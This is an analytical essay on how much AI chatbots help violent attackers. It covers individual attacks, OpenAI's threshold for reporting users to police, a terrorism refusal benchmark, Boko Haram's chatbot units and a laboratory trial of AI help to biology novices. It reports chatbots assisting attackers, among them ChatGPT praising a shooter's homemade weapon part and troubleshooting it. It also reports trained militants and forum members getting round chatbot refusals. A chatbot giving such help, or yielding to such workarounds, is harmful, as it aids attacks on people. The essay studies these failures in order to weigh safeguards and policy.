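The apparent rise in such cases since the start of 2025 is also hard to interpret. A December 2025 analysis by the publication Militant Wire, quoted by the German broadcaster DW, found a "notable rise" that year in the use of AI to plan and prepare attacks. But ordinary use of chatbots grew too, and investigators learned to look for chat logs. Head Topics reported that Brian Fishman, who heads policy on strategic risks at OpenAI, told the Southport Inquiry that the number of cases involving ChatGPT was unsurprising because it is by far the most widely used chatbot. The inquiry is a British public inquiry set up after a teenager murdered three girls at a dance class in July 2024.

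### What a search would have told them

On 1 January 2025 Matthew Livelsberger, a 37-year-old American soldier, blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump International hotel in Las Vegas. He shot himself just before the explosion, which slightly injured seven people. He had asked ChatGPT about explosives and tactics (Irish Examiner's *‘Happy (and safe) shooting!’*) and, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, about how to evade the police. OpenAI said ChatGPT had given him information already public on the internet, along with warnings. Livelsberger was a decorated member of the Special Forces, according to GNET, a research network on extremism, so he probably needed less help than most people.

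On 17 May 2025, Guy Edward Bartkus set off a car bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. The blast killed him and injured four other people. Federal investigators said he had used an AI chat program to research explosives. They also charged another man with supplying some of the materials.

In the same month, a 16-year-old boy stabbed three girls at his school in Pirkkala, Finland. All three survived. He had spent months refining a manifesto and a plan with a chatbot. According to *How the EU Can Stop AI Chatbots from Aiding Violent Attacks* (Kaun, 2026), he is said to have discussed his attack strategy with ChatGPT. The chatbot also allegedly gave him a map of the school, though as a pupil there he would have had little need for one. A knife attack also takes little technical knowledge. If the chatbot contributed anything, it probably helped him with writing and let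 him go over his plan for months, which might have strengthened his resolve.

The most detailed record concerns an attack at Florida State University on 17 April 2025, in which a gunman killed two people and injured six. Phoenix Ikner, a student there, faces murder charges and has pleaded not guilty. The magazine Mother Jones obtained his chat history, which contains more than 6,600 messages he sent to ChatGPT over a year. In the three hours before the shooting, he asked eight questions about firearms and 11 about mass shootings (Mother Jones' *Inside a mass shooter’s harrowing history with ChatGPT* (2026)). He also asked when the student union was busiest, and the shooting began there at about the time ChatGPT had given, a few minutes after his last question.

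ChatGPT probably helped the attacker mainly by being convenient. A student could have learned when the building was busy by walking past it at lunchtime, and a manual would have explained how the guns worked, but ChatGPT answered all his questions immediately in one place and ended some answers by offering more help. Earlier in the year, it had also responded to his despair with sympathy and suggested that he call crisis hotlines, apparently without much effect.

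Convenience may still count as uplift. Someone using a search engine has to choose among sources and combine what they say, and an impatient person may give up. Amodei's best objection to his own argument was that most violent people lack patience, but a chatbot reduces how much patience they need. No one can tell from a chat log, though, whether the attacker would have given up without the chatbot.

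Jonathan Hall, who reviews Britain's terrorism laws for the government, wrote in his 2025 report that gains from AI in attack planning "may be incremental rather than dramatic", and that they would probably matter more to lone attackers than to organised groups (Computer Weekly's *Terrorist potential of generative AI ‘purely theoretical’*). The Las Vegas, Palm Springs, Pirkkala and Florida attacks are consistent with incremental gains. The Delhi bombing may be an exception to his view that lone attackers benefit more, because it was the deadliest case and a group aligned with al-Qaeda carried it out. The group's "in-house engineer" had researched bomb-making with ChatGPT and YouTube, but his training may have mattered more than either.

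### Tumbler Ridge

Over several days in June 2025, Jesse Van Rootselaar described scenarios of gun violence to ChatGPT. OpenAI's software flagged her account, and human reviewers considered whether she had broken the company's rules and whether to tell the police. About a dozen employees discussed the case, according to a *Wall Street Journal* investigation summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*. Some saw a warning of real violence and urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police. The managers declined, and the company closed the account.

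Van Rootselaar used a second account, which OpenAI didn't discover until after the attack. Her conversations with ChatGPT continued until February 2026 and covered firearms, explosives, suicide and fantasies of mass shootings (Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped “sadistic” school shooter build 3D-printed weapons* (2026)). When she sent ChatGPT a photograph of a weapon part she had made, it called the part "super cute". When something she had built malfunctioned, it explained the likely fault and offered to help fix it.

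This is closer to help with skill than anything in the other cases, because the chatbot was answering questions about work that was going wrong. It resembles the technical support that Amodei imagines, though for a much simpler task. But she could have asked elsewhere, since she also joined online discussions of gun enthusiasts' videos. She had also allegedly simulated a mass shooting in a shopping mall on the gaming platform Roblox, so ChatGPT wasn't the only service where there were warning signs.

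On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, 18, shot dead her mother and her 11-year-old brother at home. She then drove to Tumbler Ridge Secondary School and killed a staff member and five children aged 12 and 13. She wounded at least 25 other people before killing herself.

OpenAI contacted the police once it learned of the attack, but the public learned of the banned account only when the *Journal* reported it 11 days after the shooting. A spokeswoman told the newspaper that the account had not met the company's standard for reporting it, which was a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others". Four Canadian ministers met the company on 24 February. Two days later O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to the minister for AI that reviewers had not identified "credible and imminent planning" in June 2025.

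OpenAI may have correctly applied a bad rule. Almost eight months passed between the ban and the shooting, so in June the attack probably wasn't imminent in any ordinary sense. Requiring a threat to be imminent has a purpose, because many violent plans lapse and a company that waits may learn more. But OpenAI had banned the user, so it could learn more only if it recognised her when she came back, and it didn't. The ban did not end her access to ChatGPT, and it meant OpenAI knew less about someone it already considered dangerous enough to exclude.

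### What OpenAI changed, and who sued

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would report the same account if it discovered it today. Its criteria, which it began revising several months before the letter, now allow that a user may be planning violence without mentioning a target, a method and a time. Mental health and behavioural experts help assess difficult cases. OpenAI also promised direct contacts with the Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic reviews of the thresholds its software uses to flag conversations. O'Leary doesn't mention rechecking accounts banned under the old criteria.

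After the revision, OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), a policy statement from April, still refers to an "imminent" and credible risk of harm to others. The company has therefore relaxed its requirements for evidence more clearly than its requirement that harm be imminent. If it would now report the June 2025 account, it must be interpreting "imminent" loosely.

OpenAI announced in an October post that ChatGPT will give less detail about past mass attacks, whatever the user's age or reason for asking, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). ChatGPT will also respond more cautiously when a user's recent chats show signs of possible violence, and OpenAI is working to apply those stricter limits to anyone it believes is under 18. OpenAI also plans to let ChatGPT end conversations in which someone keeps returning to the idea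 of seriously harming another person.

Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*, counted 30 new lawsuits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting by early September. Later that month, British Columbia and the local school board sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, under Californian law. Their case depends on whether OpenAI had a duty to warn the police, and no court has yet applied such a duty to an AI company (Sharma (2026), in *B.C. sues OpenAI*). California imposes a duty of this kind on psychotherapists whose patients threaten an identifiable person. A chatbot company has no comparable professional relationship with its users, and someone who describes shootings in general may not have named a victim. But OpenAI employed people to read such conversations and judge the danger.

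Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI in April 2026 over the university shooting. OpenAI denied the allegations and said it has a "zero-tolerance policy" towards the use of its tools for violence.

### Two editions of a terrorism benchmark

Individual cases can't show how often chatbots refuse to help. Tech Against Terrorism tried to measure refusals with its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark, which sends many models questions a terrorist might ask and grades the answers.

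The first edition, in July 2026, tested 27 models and graded 2,339 answers to single questions, on subjects from propaganda to attack planning. The models refused fully in 57 per cent of answers, and in another 15 per cent they began with a refusal or a warning but then supplied content. About a third of all answers gave what the graders considered meaningful help beyond an ordinary web search (The Media Line's *Saudi Arabia Warns AI Is Becoming a Counterterrorism Threat*).

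Each model also received a safety score out of 100. Among the four best-known chatbots, Anthropic's Claude scored 98, Google's Gemini 90, ChatGPT 86 and xAI's Grok 83, according to LBC's *AI chatbots pose 'national security threat', warns expert*. The researchers used a more advanced, paid version of Claude but the lightest consumer setting of the others, so some of Claude's lead may come from the version rather than the developer. The lighter settings are still worth testing, since an attacker may well use whatever is free.

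ChatGPT fully refused only 48 per cent of the requests but scored 86, probably because the score gives more weight to the most dangerous subjects. In an invented example where half the questions are severe and each counts nine times as much as a mild one, a model that refuses every severe question and answers every mild one refuses 50 per cent of the requests but scores 90.

The second edition, published on 9 October 2026, was much larger. It tested 162 models with 627 questions and ranked 134 of them. To pass, a model had to score at least 90 and never give a complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject (CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*). Of the ranked models, 81 failed and another 51 gave information that the researchers considered useful to terrorists (Entrevue's *Terrorism*). Only two passed, both made by Anthropic (LBC's *'Nazi coach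 on call'*).

Failing a model for a single bad answer is a strict standard. If a model gives a bad answer to only 1 in 500 questions and the test includes 300 about mass casualties (both numbers are invented), it has a 45 per cent chance of failing. This standard is reasonable for products with hundreds of millions of users, but it makes a failing model sound more helpful to terrorists than it usually is. On average, standard models gave usable answers to 1.9 per cent of questions when the user openly claimed to be planning an attack, and to 16.9 per cent when the user gave a harmless reason for asking (ČT24's *Mnohým AI chybí dostatečná opatření při dotazech vztažených k terorismu, varuje zpráva* (2026)).

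In both editions, open-weight models whose safeguards somebody had removed answered most or all of what the researchers asked.

Adam Hadley, who runs Tech Against Terrorism, calls the July results a lower bound because a real attacker could keep asking. The results could also overstate the danger, because the benchmark measures whether a model provides what the user requested, not whether a person could carry it out. Graders can judge whether an answer goes beyond a web search, but only a trial with people can test whether it makes them more capable.

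The benchmark's questions also differ from some that attackers asked. Almost anyone who asks when a student union is busy means no harm, and a chatbot that refused such questions would be useless. The question becomes alarming only after a series of others about mass shootings, so a safeguard that judges each question separately will miss it. OpenAI's plan to take recent chats into account addresses this weakness more directly than a higher refusal rate would, though it requires software to monitor each user's conversations.

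### When to tell the police

OpenAI made more than 200 reports to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, according to the company's own post of 30 October. Some accounts of the Southport evidence, such as Head Topics' *KI im Dienste des Terrors*, give the year as 2025. Based on the 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had in late 2025, 200 reports would be one for every 4 million users.

The number of referrals is hard to judge without knowing what they led to. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no breakdown by country or type of threat, no number of arrests and no figure for an earlier quarter. OpenAI said the reports were helping to disrupt violent plots and linked to two news stories, one about a cyberstalking case in Florida and the other about a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old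 son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI about the farmer, and the FBI told the Brazilian government. He spent 54 days in custody before his release in August with an electronic tag. His lawyer denies the accusation and says that OpenAI gave investigators only what the man had typed, without ChatGPT's replies.

That case could be a prevented murder or a false alarm, and nobody outside it can yet tell which. The chatbot's missing replies matter because the user's words would mean something different if the chatbot had encouraged or invented part of the plan. A company has an interest in leaving out its chatbot's replies, so police should ask for both sides of the conversation.

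A simple calculation shows why false alarms are unavoidable. Let *p* be the chance that a user will attack, *e* the chance that a report would prevent the attack, *L* the harm the attack would do, and *C* the cost of reporting someone who would never have attacked. For small *p*, reporting does more good than harm when

*p* > *C* / (*e* × *L*)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a school shooting is 10,000 times as harmful as a needless police visit, and that reporting a real attacker would prevent the attack one time in five. A company should then report anyone with more than a 1 in 2,000 chance of attacking. At that threshold, 1,999 of every 2,000 people reported would be harmless. Reporting them might still be right, but if a police visit often led to weeks in jail, it would be very hard on them, and *C*, the harm of a needless report, would be much larger.

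The volume of reports also affects *e*. If so many arrive that a report has only a 1 in 50 chance of preventing an attack, the threshold in the example rises to 1 in 200. YouTube's head of UK public policy, Alexander Rawle, made a similar argument at the Southport Inquiry, saying the authorities would be "inundated" if the company reported all the hate speech it removed (LBC's *Police would be ‘inundated’ if YouTube reported all hate speech, inquiry hears*). Nicholas Moss, counsel to the inquiry, asked whether he was seriously suggesting that the police wouldn't want such information. Rawle is probably right about hate speech as a whole, but his argument is much weaker against reporting a small number of accounts that human reviewers have found alarming.

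The Southport case shows that reporting someone to the authorities does not guarantee that they will be stopped. Prevent, the government's counter-radicalisation programme, received three referrals about Axel Rudakubana, the Southport murderer, before the attack, but the authorities failed to act on the warnings effectively. The first phase of the inquiry found that he "could and should have been" stopped. The second phase, which began in July 2026, is examining how the authorities manage people fixated on violence, and the role of the internet (Temple Garden Chambers' *Southport Inquiry Phase 2 Begins* (2026)). Canadian police might likewise have done little with a report about Van Rootselaar in June 2025, although they would have had almost eight months to act.

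Privacy is the best reason for caution about reporting users. People tell chatbots about anger and suicidal thoughts that they hide from everyone else, and many write violent fiction. If they expect to be reported, some who need help will stop asking for it, and the few who are dangerous may move to an open-weight model on their own computer. Hadley raised the use of such models in his evidence to the inquiry.

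These objections are strong against scanning everyone's conversations for vague signs of violence and sending the results to the police, but weaker in a case like Tumbler Ridge, where staff had already read the conversations and the company had closed the account. Most of the intrusion had happened, and the company still had to decide whether to share what its staff knew. When a company bans an account for violence after human review, it seems reasonable to drop the requirement that a threat be imminent and to report the account if experienced reviewers are seriously worried. The first response could be a welfare check rather than an arrest, which would limit the harm from mistakes.

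OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, but it hasn't committed to publishing how many reports it makes about accounts in each country or how many accounts it bans. To judge whether its threshold for reporting accounts is right, outsiders would need to know how many reports turned out to involve a credible threat, how many did not, and how many attackers had accounts that the company reviewed and chose not to report.

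## Boko Haram's use of chatbots

Former members of Boko Haram, a jihadist movement in north-east Nigeria, say that both of its factions set up teams to ask chatbots questions. Antonia Juelich, who studies terrorism and technology at the Cambridge Programme on AI Science and Policy, published their accounts in July 2026 in the study *God Has Helped Us, and So Will AI*. Boko Haram had engineers, commanders and camps where fighters could practise what they had learned from a chatbot, unlike most of the attackers who planned alone.

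The insurgency has killed more than 35,000 people and displaced over two million, according to Premium Times' *Boko Haram used ChatGPT, other AI tools to plan attacks, build bombs*. The fighting had gone on for about 14 years before anyone in the movement used a chatbot, and Juelich did not measure AI's contribution to the deaths and displacement. The members already wanted to fight, so the case is evidence about AI's effect on knowledge and skill rather than on motivation.

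### Trainers, units and ranks

Juelich held 57 interviews with 27 former members in 2025 and 2026. Some had belonged to Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP), the faction aligned with Islamic State, and others to the rival faction, JAS.

Former ISWAP members said foreign operatives came several times between 2023 and 2025 to train selected commanders. One session brought together 30 to 50 leaders and fighters from across the faction's territory, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. In *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks* (Chow, 2026), a former commander recalls dozens of members watching a big screen while "the white guys" taught them. According to another report of the interviews, the phrase meant men from Libya, France and Arab countries. The trainers supplied laptops and paid subscriptions, and helped online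 afterwards. JAS had its own trainers, who came through different jihadist contacts.

Each faction then created units to run the accounts, question the chatbots, turn the answers into advice and train commanders. Their staff included bomb-makers, gun specialists and engineers (CounterVortex's *Nigerian jihadists turn to AI*). A former JAS commander described a unit of 23 people working in a solar-powered building, according to the Greek news site Dnews' *«Απλώς ρώτα το Grok»*.

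Ordinary fighters generally could not use the chatbots. They passed questions up to a commander or a unit member, who asked the chatbot and sent back the answer. Juelich explains in the podcast *How Terrorist Groups are Using Artificial Intelligence* (Byman, Bacon and Juelich, 2026) that the movement relies heavily on coercion and doesn't trust its foot soldiers, so it restricts their use of chatbots and also limits who may have a phone or go online.

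### What the units asked, and what the chatbots refused

The former members said they had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek before, during and after attacks. They asked about weapons, explosives, tactics, logistics and how to avoid detection, and they reviewed failed operations.

Boko Haram takes much of its equipment from soldiers. When fighters captured an unfamiliar weapon, the group used to wait for contacts abroad to answer questions or for a trainer to arrive. With a chatbot, commanders could identify the weapon and learn to maintain it the same day. The foreign network already had this expertise, so chatbots mainly helped the group get it faster.

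Other claims are harder to assess. One former fighter said the group once sent 200 men on an attack and lost 60, and that it had learned from AI that sending 20 sometimes makes more sense. But at the same 30 per cent death rate, a group of 20 would lose only 6 men, so smaller units would lose fewer men even if their tactics were no better. To judge the advice, one would need to know how often the smaller attacks succeeded.

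The chatbots sometimes refused requests, and companies suspended accounts. Former members said these obstacles were manageable because trained users could get past some safeguards and ask the outside trainers for help with others. Users asked about explosives design and attack planning, which safeguards are supposed to block, but also asked general questions that a chatbot would answer for anyone.

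The study doesn't test whether the same methods would work on current models. Anthropic told the Washington Examiner (*How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence*, 2026) that its safeguards are built to refuse requests about violence, attack planning and explosives, and OpenAI said it can disable accounts and block related ones. Some companies told Juelich that their safeguards had improved since the period she studied. She accepts this but says "we are only as strong as the weakest one".

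Someone who can try several chatbots is more likely to get a dangerous request answered. In a hypothetical case, six companies' chatbots each refuse such a request 90 per cent of the time, independently of one another. All six would then refuse 53 per cent of the time (0.9<sup>6</sup>), so someone with access to all of them would get an answer almost half the time. Refusals probably aren't independent in practice, since developers use similar methods, but models differ widely, as the terrorism benchmark showed. Juelich therefore wants minimum standards for every provider, and tests in which trained teams share methods and keep trying, as Boko Haram's units did.

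### How a group turns an answer into a skill

*The handler was the app*, by dexteringram, retells a story about trenches that Nigerian soldiers had dug around their bases to stop fighters who attacked on motorcycles. A commander who had seen a film in which a motorcycle jumped a bridge described the problem to a chatbot, which gave him steps to follow. Mechanics adjusted the motorcycles for acceleration. The riders dug their own trenches, practised until they stopped falling in, and then took the base.

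The chatbot supplied only text. The idea came from a film, the mechanics already knew engines, and the riders learned the skill by repetition. A chatbot can't replace that kind of practice, but a group can use one to find out what to practise. A group can also divide the work among its members, while someone acting alone would have to be the commander, the mechanic and the rider.

Boko Haram could also survive mistakes that would end a lone attacker's plot, because when an experiment kills one member, the others can still learn from it. Former members said people had died in experiments with explosives after apparently following a chatbot's instructions, though Juelich couldn't establish whether the instructions were wrong or somebody carried them out badly. "Trial and error can kill you," one said. "AI gives you accuracy." The deaths suggest that using a chatbot evidently didn't remove the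 errors from that work.

The units' specialists offered some protection against false answers. Former members knew that chatbots make things up and said they sometimes had to "supplement with our brain". False answers may therefore hinder a lone beginner more than an organisation with its own experts.

Like Boko Haram, Aum Shinrikyo had specialists, but it had to hide its work from the Japanese police, and its leaders ignored tests that showed their products didn't work. Boko Haram could practise in its camps, and its units reviewed what had gone wrong after attacks. The lack of these two advantages held Aum back more than the lack of a chatbot.

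A unit that trains others also preserves what it learns. Suppose each member has a 30 per cent chance of dying or leaving in any year. If only one member has a skill, the group has a 34 per cent chance of still having it after three years. If five members have it, the chance is 88 per cent, even if they train nobody else. These figures are invented, and they hold only if members are lost independently. An air strike on the unit's building could kill all five at once.

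Organisation therefore has drawbacks. Laptops, subscriptions and accounts leave traces, and meetings can be attacked. Tricia Bacon, who studies terrorist groups at American University, found that frequent American air strikes in Somalia have made al-Shabaab, another jihadist insurgency, closely monitor its own use of phones and the internet. Al-Shabaab is also still learning to use drones, and Bacon doubts that any organisation can easily adopt two new technologies at once. In Mogadishu, the government seems to be gaining more from AI than the insurgents are, through cameras that track vehicles and drivers.

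### What the testimony can support

The study includes no evidence from chat logs, recovered laptops or company records, and Juelich acknowledges that she could not corroborate several of the claims. The 57 interviews came from only 27 people. Accounts from members who attended the same training session, or heard the same story in a camp, are not independent. Former fighters might exaggerate to make their knowledge seem valuable, or play down their own actions.

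The central account is more credible because members of rival factions with separate trainers described similar arrangements, which would be unlikely if either group had invented them. Juelich had also worked on Boko Haram for almost a decade and had time to build trust. It therefore seems likely that the units exist, though individual stories about them are less certain.

Juelich records what members believed about AI's effects, and she doesn't claim that AI made otherwise impossible attacks possible. Her strongest example is ISWAP's work on arming drones. Members said that AI finally gave them the specific answers they needed, after long experimentation, internet searches and foreign help. But the faction could have succeeded because of the foreign help, or because its earlier experiments were close to working, and nobody can tell from members' memories alone how much each contributed.

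The accounts also stop in mid-2025. Since then, safeguards have improved but the models have become much more capable, so a group like this might now get either more or less help from them. The practice appears to have continued elsewhere. Dnews reports that researchers from Tech Against Terrorism, the non-profit behind the benchmark, infiltrated an online forum that supports Islamic State and found participants teaching one another to use AI and get round its restrictions.

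Better evidence probably exists, but it is divided among companies with account records, intelligence agencies with classified reports, and researchers with interviews. Rebecca Hersman, a national security expert, has proposed a centre where cleared officials and company representatives could combine this evidence. Analysts could come much closer to measuring uplift if they had dates for the training sessions. They could then check whether newly trained commanders began to kill more people or lose fewer fighters per attack than commanders still waiting for training.

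### What members said about mass-casualty weapons

Some former members were open to using mass-casualty weapons, but everything the factions did with AI was conventional. Juelich says the leadership had apparently discussed biological weapons, which seemed out of reach. The leaders disagreed about releasing such a weapon but not about acquiring one. She infers that a group might want one as leverage, much as states want nuclear weapons, and considers chemical weapons the more realistic danger for now.

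An insurgency needs recruits and supporters, and a contagious disease could spread among them too. This gives it a reason to hold back that a lone nihilist or an apocalyptic cult may not have. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a Center for Strategic and International Studies brief by Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian, makes this point about Islamic State and describes people who want mass death for its own sake as a greater danger. Bacon similarly worries less about a group like al-Shabaab than about a future Aum Shinrikyo.

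The members' confidence in chatbots is still a concern. One told Juelich, "We believe it knows everything," according to Modern Ghana's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror*. If leaders have avoided biological weapons because they expect to fail, such confidence could lead them to try, whether or not the chatbot could help.

### The sceptical case from affordance theory

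In May 2026, two months before the study appeared, three security researchers in Britain argued that fears about terrorists' use of AI were often overstated. They relied on affordance theory, which began with the psychologist James Gibson. An affordance is a use that an environment or tool makes possible. A tree can provide food, an escape from a predator or a view. A tool's affordances depend on the user as well as the design, and may have nothing to do with its intended purpose. In the 1970s, for example, the Provisional IRA found that a cheap pocket timer, sold to remind drivers when their parking would run out, could also serve as a bomb timer.

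The three researchers accepted that AI is cheap, widely available and useful to terrorists for research and propaganda, but they found little evidence that it had significantly improved terrorists' ability to attack. They argued that terrorists quickly adopt new ways of communicating but usually attack with whatever is cheap, simple and reliable. Chemical and biological weapons still require a great deal of skill, and AI mostly makes existing work more efficient.

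Some researchers have suggested that jihadists might have made little use of AI because it solves few operational problems, exposes them to surveillance, and lacks religious authority in the eyes of their supporters. Juelich's study of Boko Haram weakens this account. Former members described frequent operational use, and the commander whose words gave the study its title saw no conflict between AI and God. Some jihadist supporters did argue online that AI was un-Islamic, but Juelich thinks such debates are a poor guide to what armed groups do in private. The researchers also pointed to poor internet access in countries such as Chad, which borders north-east Nigeria, but Boko Haram needed only a few connected laptops because the units that had them answered questions for everyone else.

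The study weakens their claim about capability less. Members mostly described using chatbots to do familiar things faster or better, which the preference for cheap and reliable tools helps explain. Chatbots are cheap and easy to use, and the units applied them to guns, motorcycles and homemade bombs. The claim that biological work requires skill also holds, since Boko Haram's leaders themselves thought biological weapons were out of reach.

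In affordance theory, a false affordance is something a user wrongly believes a tool can do. The main weakness in Juelich's evidence is that interviews about perceived gains cannot distinguish false affordances from real ones. For example, a commander whose raids improve after he consults a chatbot may credit the chatbot when the improvement came from his riders practising more.

### New capability, or a better version of the old one

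Experts who have discussed the study since July mostly describe the change as gradual. Graig Klein, who studies terrorism at Leiden University, calls AI a "force multiplier" that is less likely to produce new kinds of attack. Bacon estimates improvements of 5 or 10 per cent, perhaps 20, in some activities of some groups. Byman and Subrahmanian also expect AI's effect on terrorism to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary".

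Juelich agrees that most gains so far are in efficiency but objects to how analysts define a new capability. Armed drones were new to ISWAP even though other forces had already used them. Chemical weapons are more than a century old but would still be new to almost every terrorist group. If analysts count only inventions as new, they will overlook the changes that matter most to the people under attack.

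She also argues that small gains can accumulate until a group solves a problem it previously could not. The effects of modest help at each stage multiply, as in the invented example of an adviser to Aum Shinrikyo, and the combined effect is largest where a group usually fails. If every stage of a raid already succeeds 95% of the time, no stage can improve much. Efficiency could therefore matter a good deal for weapons that no group has mastered, even if AI contributes nothing new.

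Bacon thinks organisations that form now and build their methods around AI from the start will be more revealing cases. Boko Haram already knew how to fight, so a chatbot could only improve its existing habits. A new group without such habits might learn faster, or might depend on advice it couldn't check.

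## A laboratory trial of novices with AI help

Randomised trials can measure uplift, which interviews with former Boko Haram members couldn't. In the largest trial of this kind in a biology laboratory, 153 novices, about half of them with AI help, attempted harmless versions of the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Those with AI completed the main series of steps slightly less often than those with only the internet, but did slightly better at most of the separate tasks.

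The trial is evidence about knowledge and skill rather than motivation, because its participants were paid volunteers and nothing they made could have caused mass harm.

### How the trial worked

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports a trial that the non-profit Active Site ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. The researchers recruited adults around Boston through universities, social media and community events, and accepted only those with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. About four fifths were undergraduates and half came from biological subjects, so the participants probably knew more biology than most people, despite their lack of laboratory experience.

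An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 people to the internet group and 77 to the AI group. The internet group could use search engines, textbooks and videos and read online forums, but the researchers blocked chatbots, email and messaging. The AI group had the same resources plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. These models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests, so the trial measured how much the models could help if safeguards failed.

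Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The staff taught them safety and gave them goals, but no instructions for reaching them. Participants had to choose the materials they needed from a list that included irrelevant ones.

The trial had five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, joining pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring an amount of RNA. The middle three formed the core sequence. Before the trial began, the researchers registered their main outcome, or primary endpoint, as the share of people who completed all three. They used unrelated, harmless materials for the tasks so that nobody could combine the results into something dangerous.

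The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them. After the trial, but before learning who had been in which group, the researchers lowered the pass mark for producing the virus because they had supplied too little material to meet the original one. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by AI companies, provided part of the funding. Funders advised on the design but had no authority over it. The researchers also registered the main outcome in advance, which left less room for anyone to favour a particular result.

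### Two results that seem to disagree

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6 per cent). A difference this small could easily be due to chance. The table gives both groups' success rates for each task and the ratio between the two rates, where a ratio above 1 means the AI group did better.

| Task | Internet only | With AI | Ratio |
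|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes | 77.6% | 81.8% | 1.05 |
| Growing human cells | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 |
| Joining pieces of DNA | 18.4% | 15.6% | 0.85 |
| Producing a harmless virus | 11.8% | 18.2% | 1.54 |
| Measuring RNA | 6.6% | 10.4% | 1.58 |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 |

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also combined the five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences in ability. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely. If the model is right, there is a 95 per cent probability that the true ratio lies between 0.74 and 2.62 (the credible interval), and an 85.5 per cent probability that AI helps at all.

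The two results differ in direction mainly because they use different amounts of data. The main result depends on nine people who finished, and if two more people with AI had finished, the AI group would have been ahead by 7.8 to 6.6 per cent. The combined estimate uses about 280 successes at individual tasks. The core sequence also requires joining pieces of DNA, the one task at which the AI group did worse, and success at other tasks could not compensate for failing that one.

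The combined estimate also has a weakness, because Hong and colleagues devised it after the trial, when researchers have more freedom to choose an analysis that finds an effect. However, other versions of their model gave similar overall estimates. Both results are also compatible with no effect, so they conflict much less than they appear to from the two headline numbers.

The trial was too small to reliably detect a modest benefit from AI, because fewer participants succeeded than planned for. The researchers had expected about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to complete the core sequence. At the actual success rates, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The results make a gain of 20 percentage points very unlikely, but they provide little evidence on whether AI made a small chance of success somewhat larger.

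Other measurements mostly favour AI. People who had it succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. The researchers divided the last four tasks into 22 stages, and for all but the final stage of joining DNA, more people reached the stage with AI than without it. AI seems to have helped people get started and keep going more than it helped them finish.

Amodei reported a doubling or tripling from the same period, and the trial's interval includes a doubling but not a tripling. Anthropic may have measured success differently, but the independent result suggests that the lower end of Amodei's range is more realistic, at least for novices doing physical work.

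### Multiplying over five steps

Someone making a weapon would have to succeed at every step, but multiplying the gains across steps gives a very uncertain estimate of AI's overall effect. Over five steps, a gain of 1.4 times per step gives 1.4<sup>5</sup>, or about 5.4. The bottom of the interval gives 0.74<sup>5</sup> = 0.22, and the top gives 2.62<sup>5</sup> = 123. By this reasoning, AI might cut the chance of success by nearly four fifths or multiply it by more than a hundred.

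That range exaggerates the uncertainty if AI's effect varies from step to step, because its ends assume that all five steps lie at the same extreme. The figure of 5.4 is also unreliable, because a probability can't exceed 1. In the trial, 77.6 per cent of the internet group passed the task of measuring small volumes, and multiplying that by 1.4 gives 109 per cent. Even perfect help could have multiplied the success rate at that task by at most 1.29.

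Multiplying also assumes that success at one step is unrelated to success at another. The internet group's rates for the three core tasks multiply to 1.2 per cent (0.553 × 0.184 × 0.118), or about one of its 76 members, yet five people completed all three. Some participants were presumably more careful or more able than others and did well at several tasks. The trial's design also linked the tasks, because people had to succeed at growing cells before they could try to produce the virus.

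When steps are connected in this way, gains can overlap. Suppose the same 10 per cent of people succeed at all five steps, and AI raises this to 14 per cent. Success at each step is then 1.4 times as high, and so is success at the whole project. Multiplying the five gains together would wrongly give 5.4 times. The researchers' model, which allows for differences in ability, estimates a gain of 1.32 times for the whole core sequence, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Multiplying three gains of 1.4 together would have given 2.7.

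The example of the invented adviser to Aum Shinrikyo, who doubled the chance of success at each of four independent steps, therefore shows the largest total effect that modest help could have under simple assumptions. Small gains might still add up in a real project, particularly where different people do different steps, but the trial gives no reason to expect them to multiply as they do in the example.

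### Tests of knowledge and tests of skill

Early studies of uplift were done only on paper. In January 2024 RAND, an American research organisation, reported that the language models of the time did not measurably change the risk of a biological attack. It had asked 15 groups of three people to plan one, according to Walsh (2024) in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, who warned against treating the result as conclusive. The result now has mainly historical value, because the models have improved so much and a written plan was never evidence that a group could carry it out.

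Results on written tests have since become much less reassuring. The Virology Capabilities Test, published in 2025, consists of expert-written questions about laboratory methods and what to do when an experiment fails. OpenAI's o3, one of the models in the trial, outperformed 94 per cent of virologists on questions in their own specialities, according to a post by one of the trial's senior authors, published by METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems.

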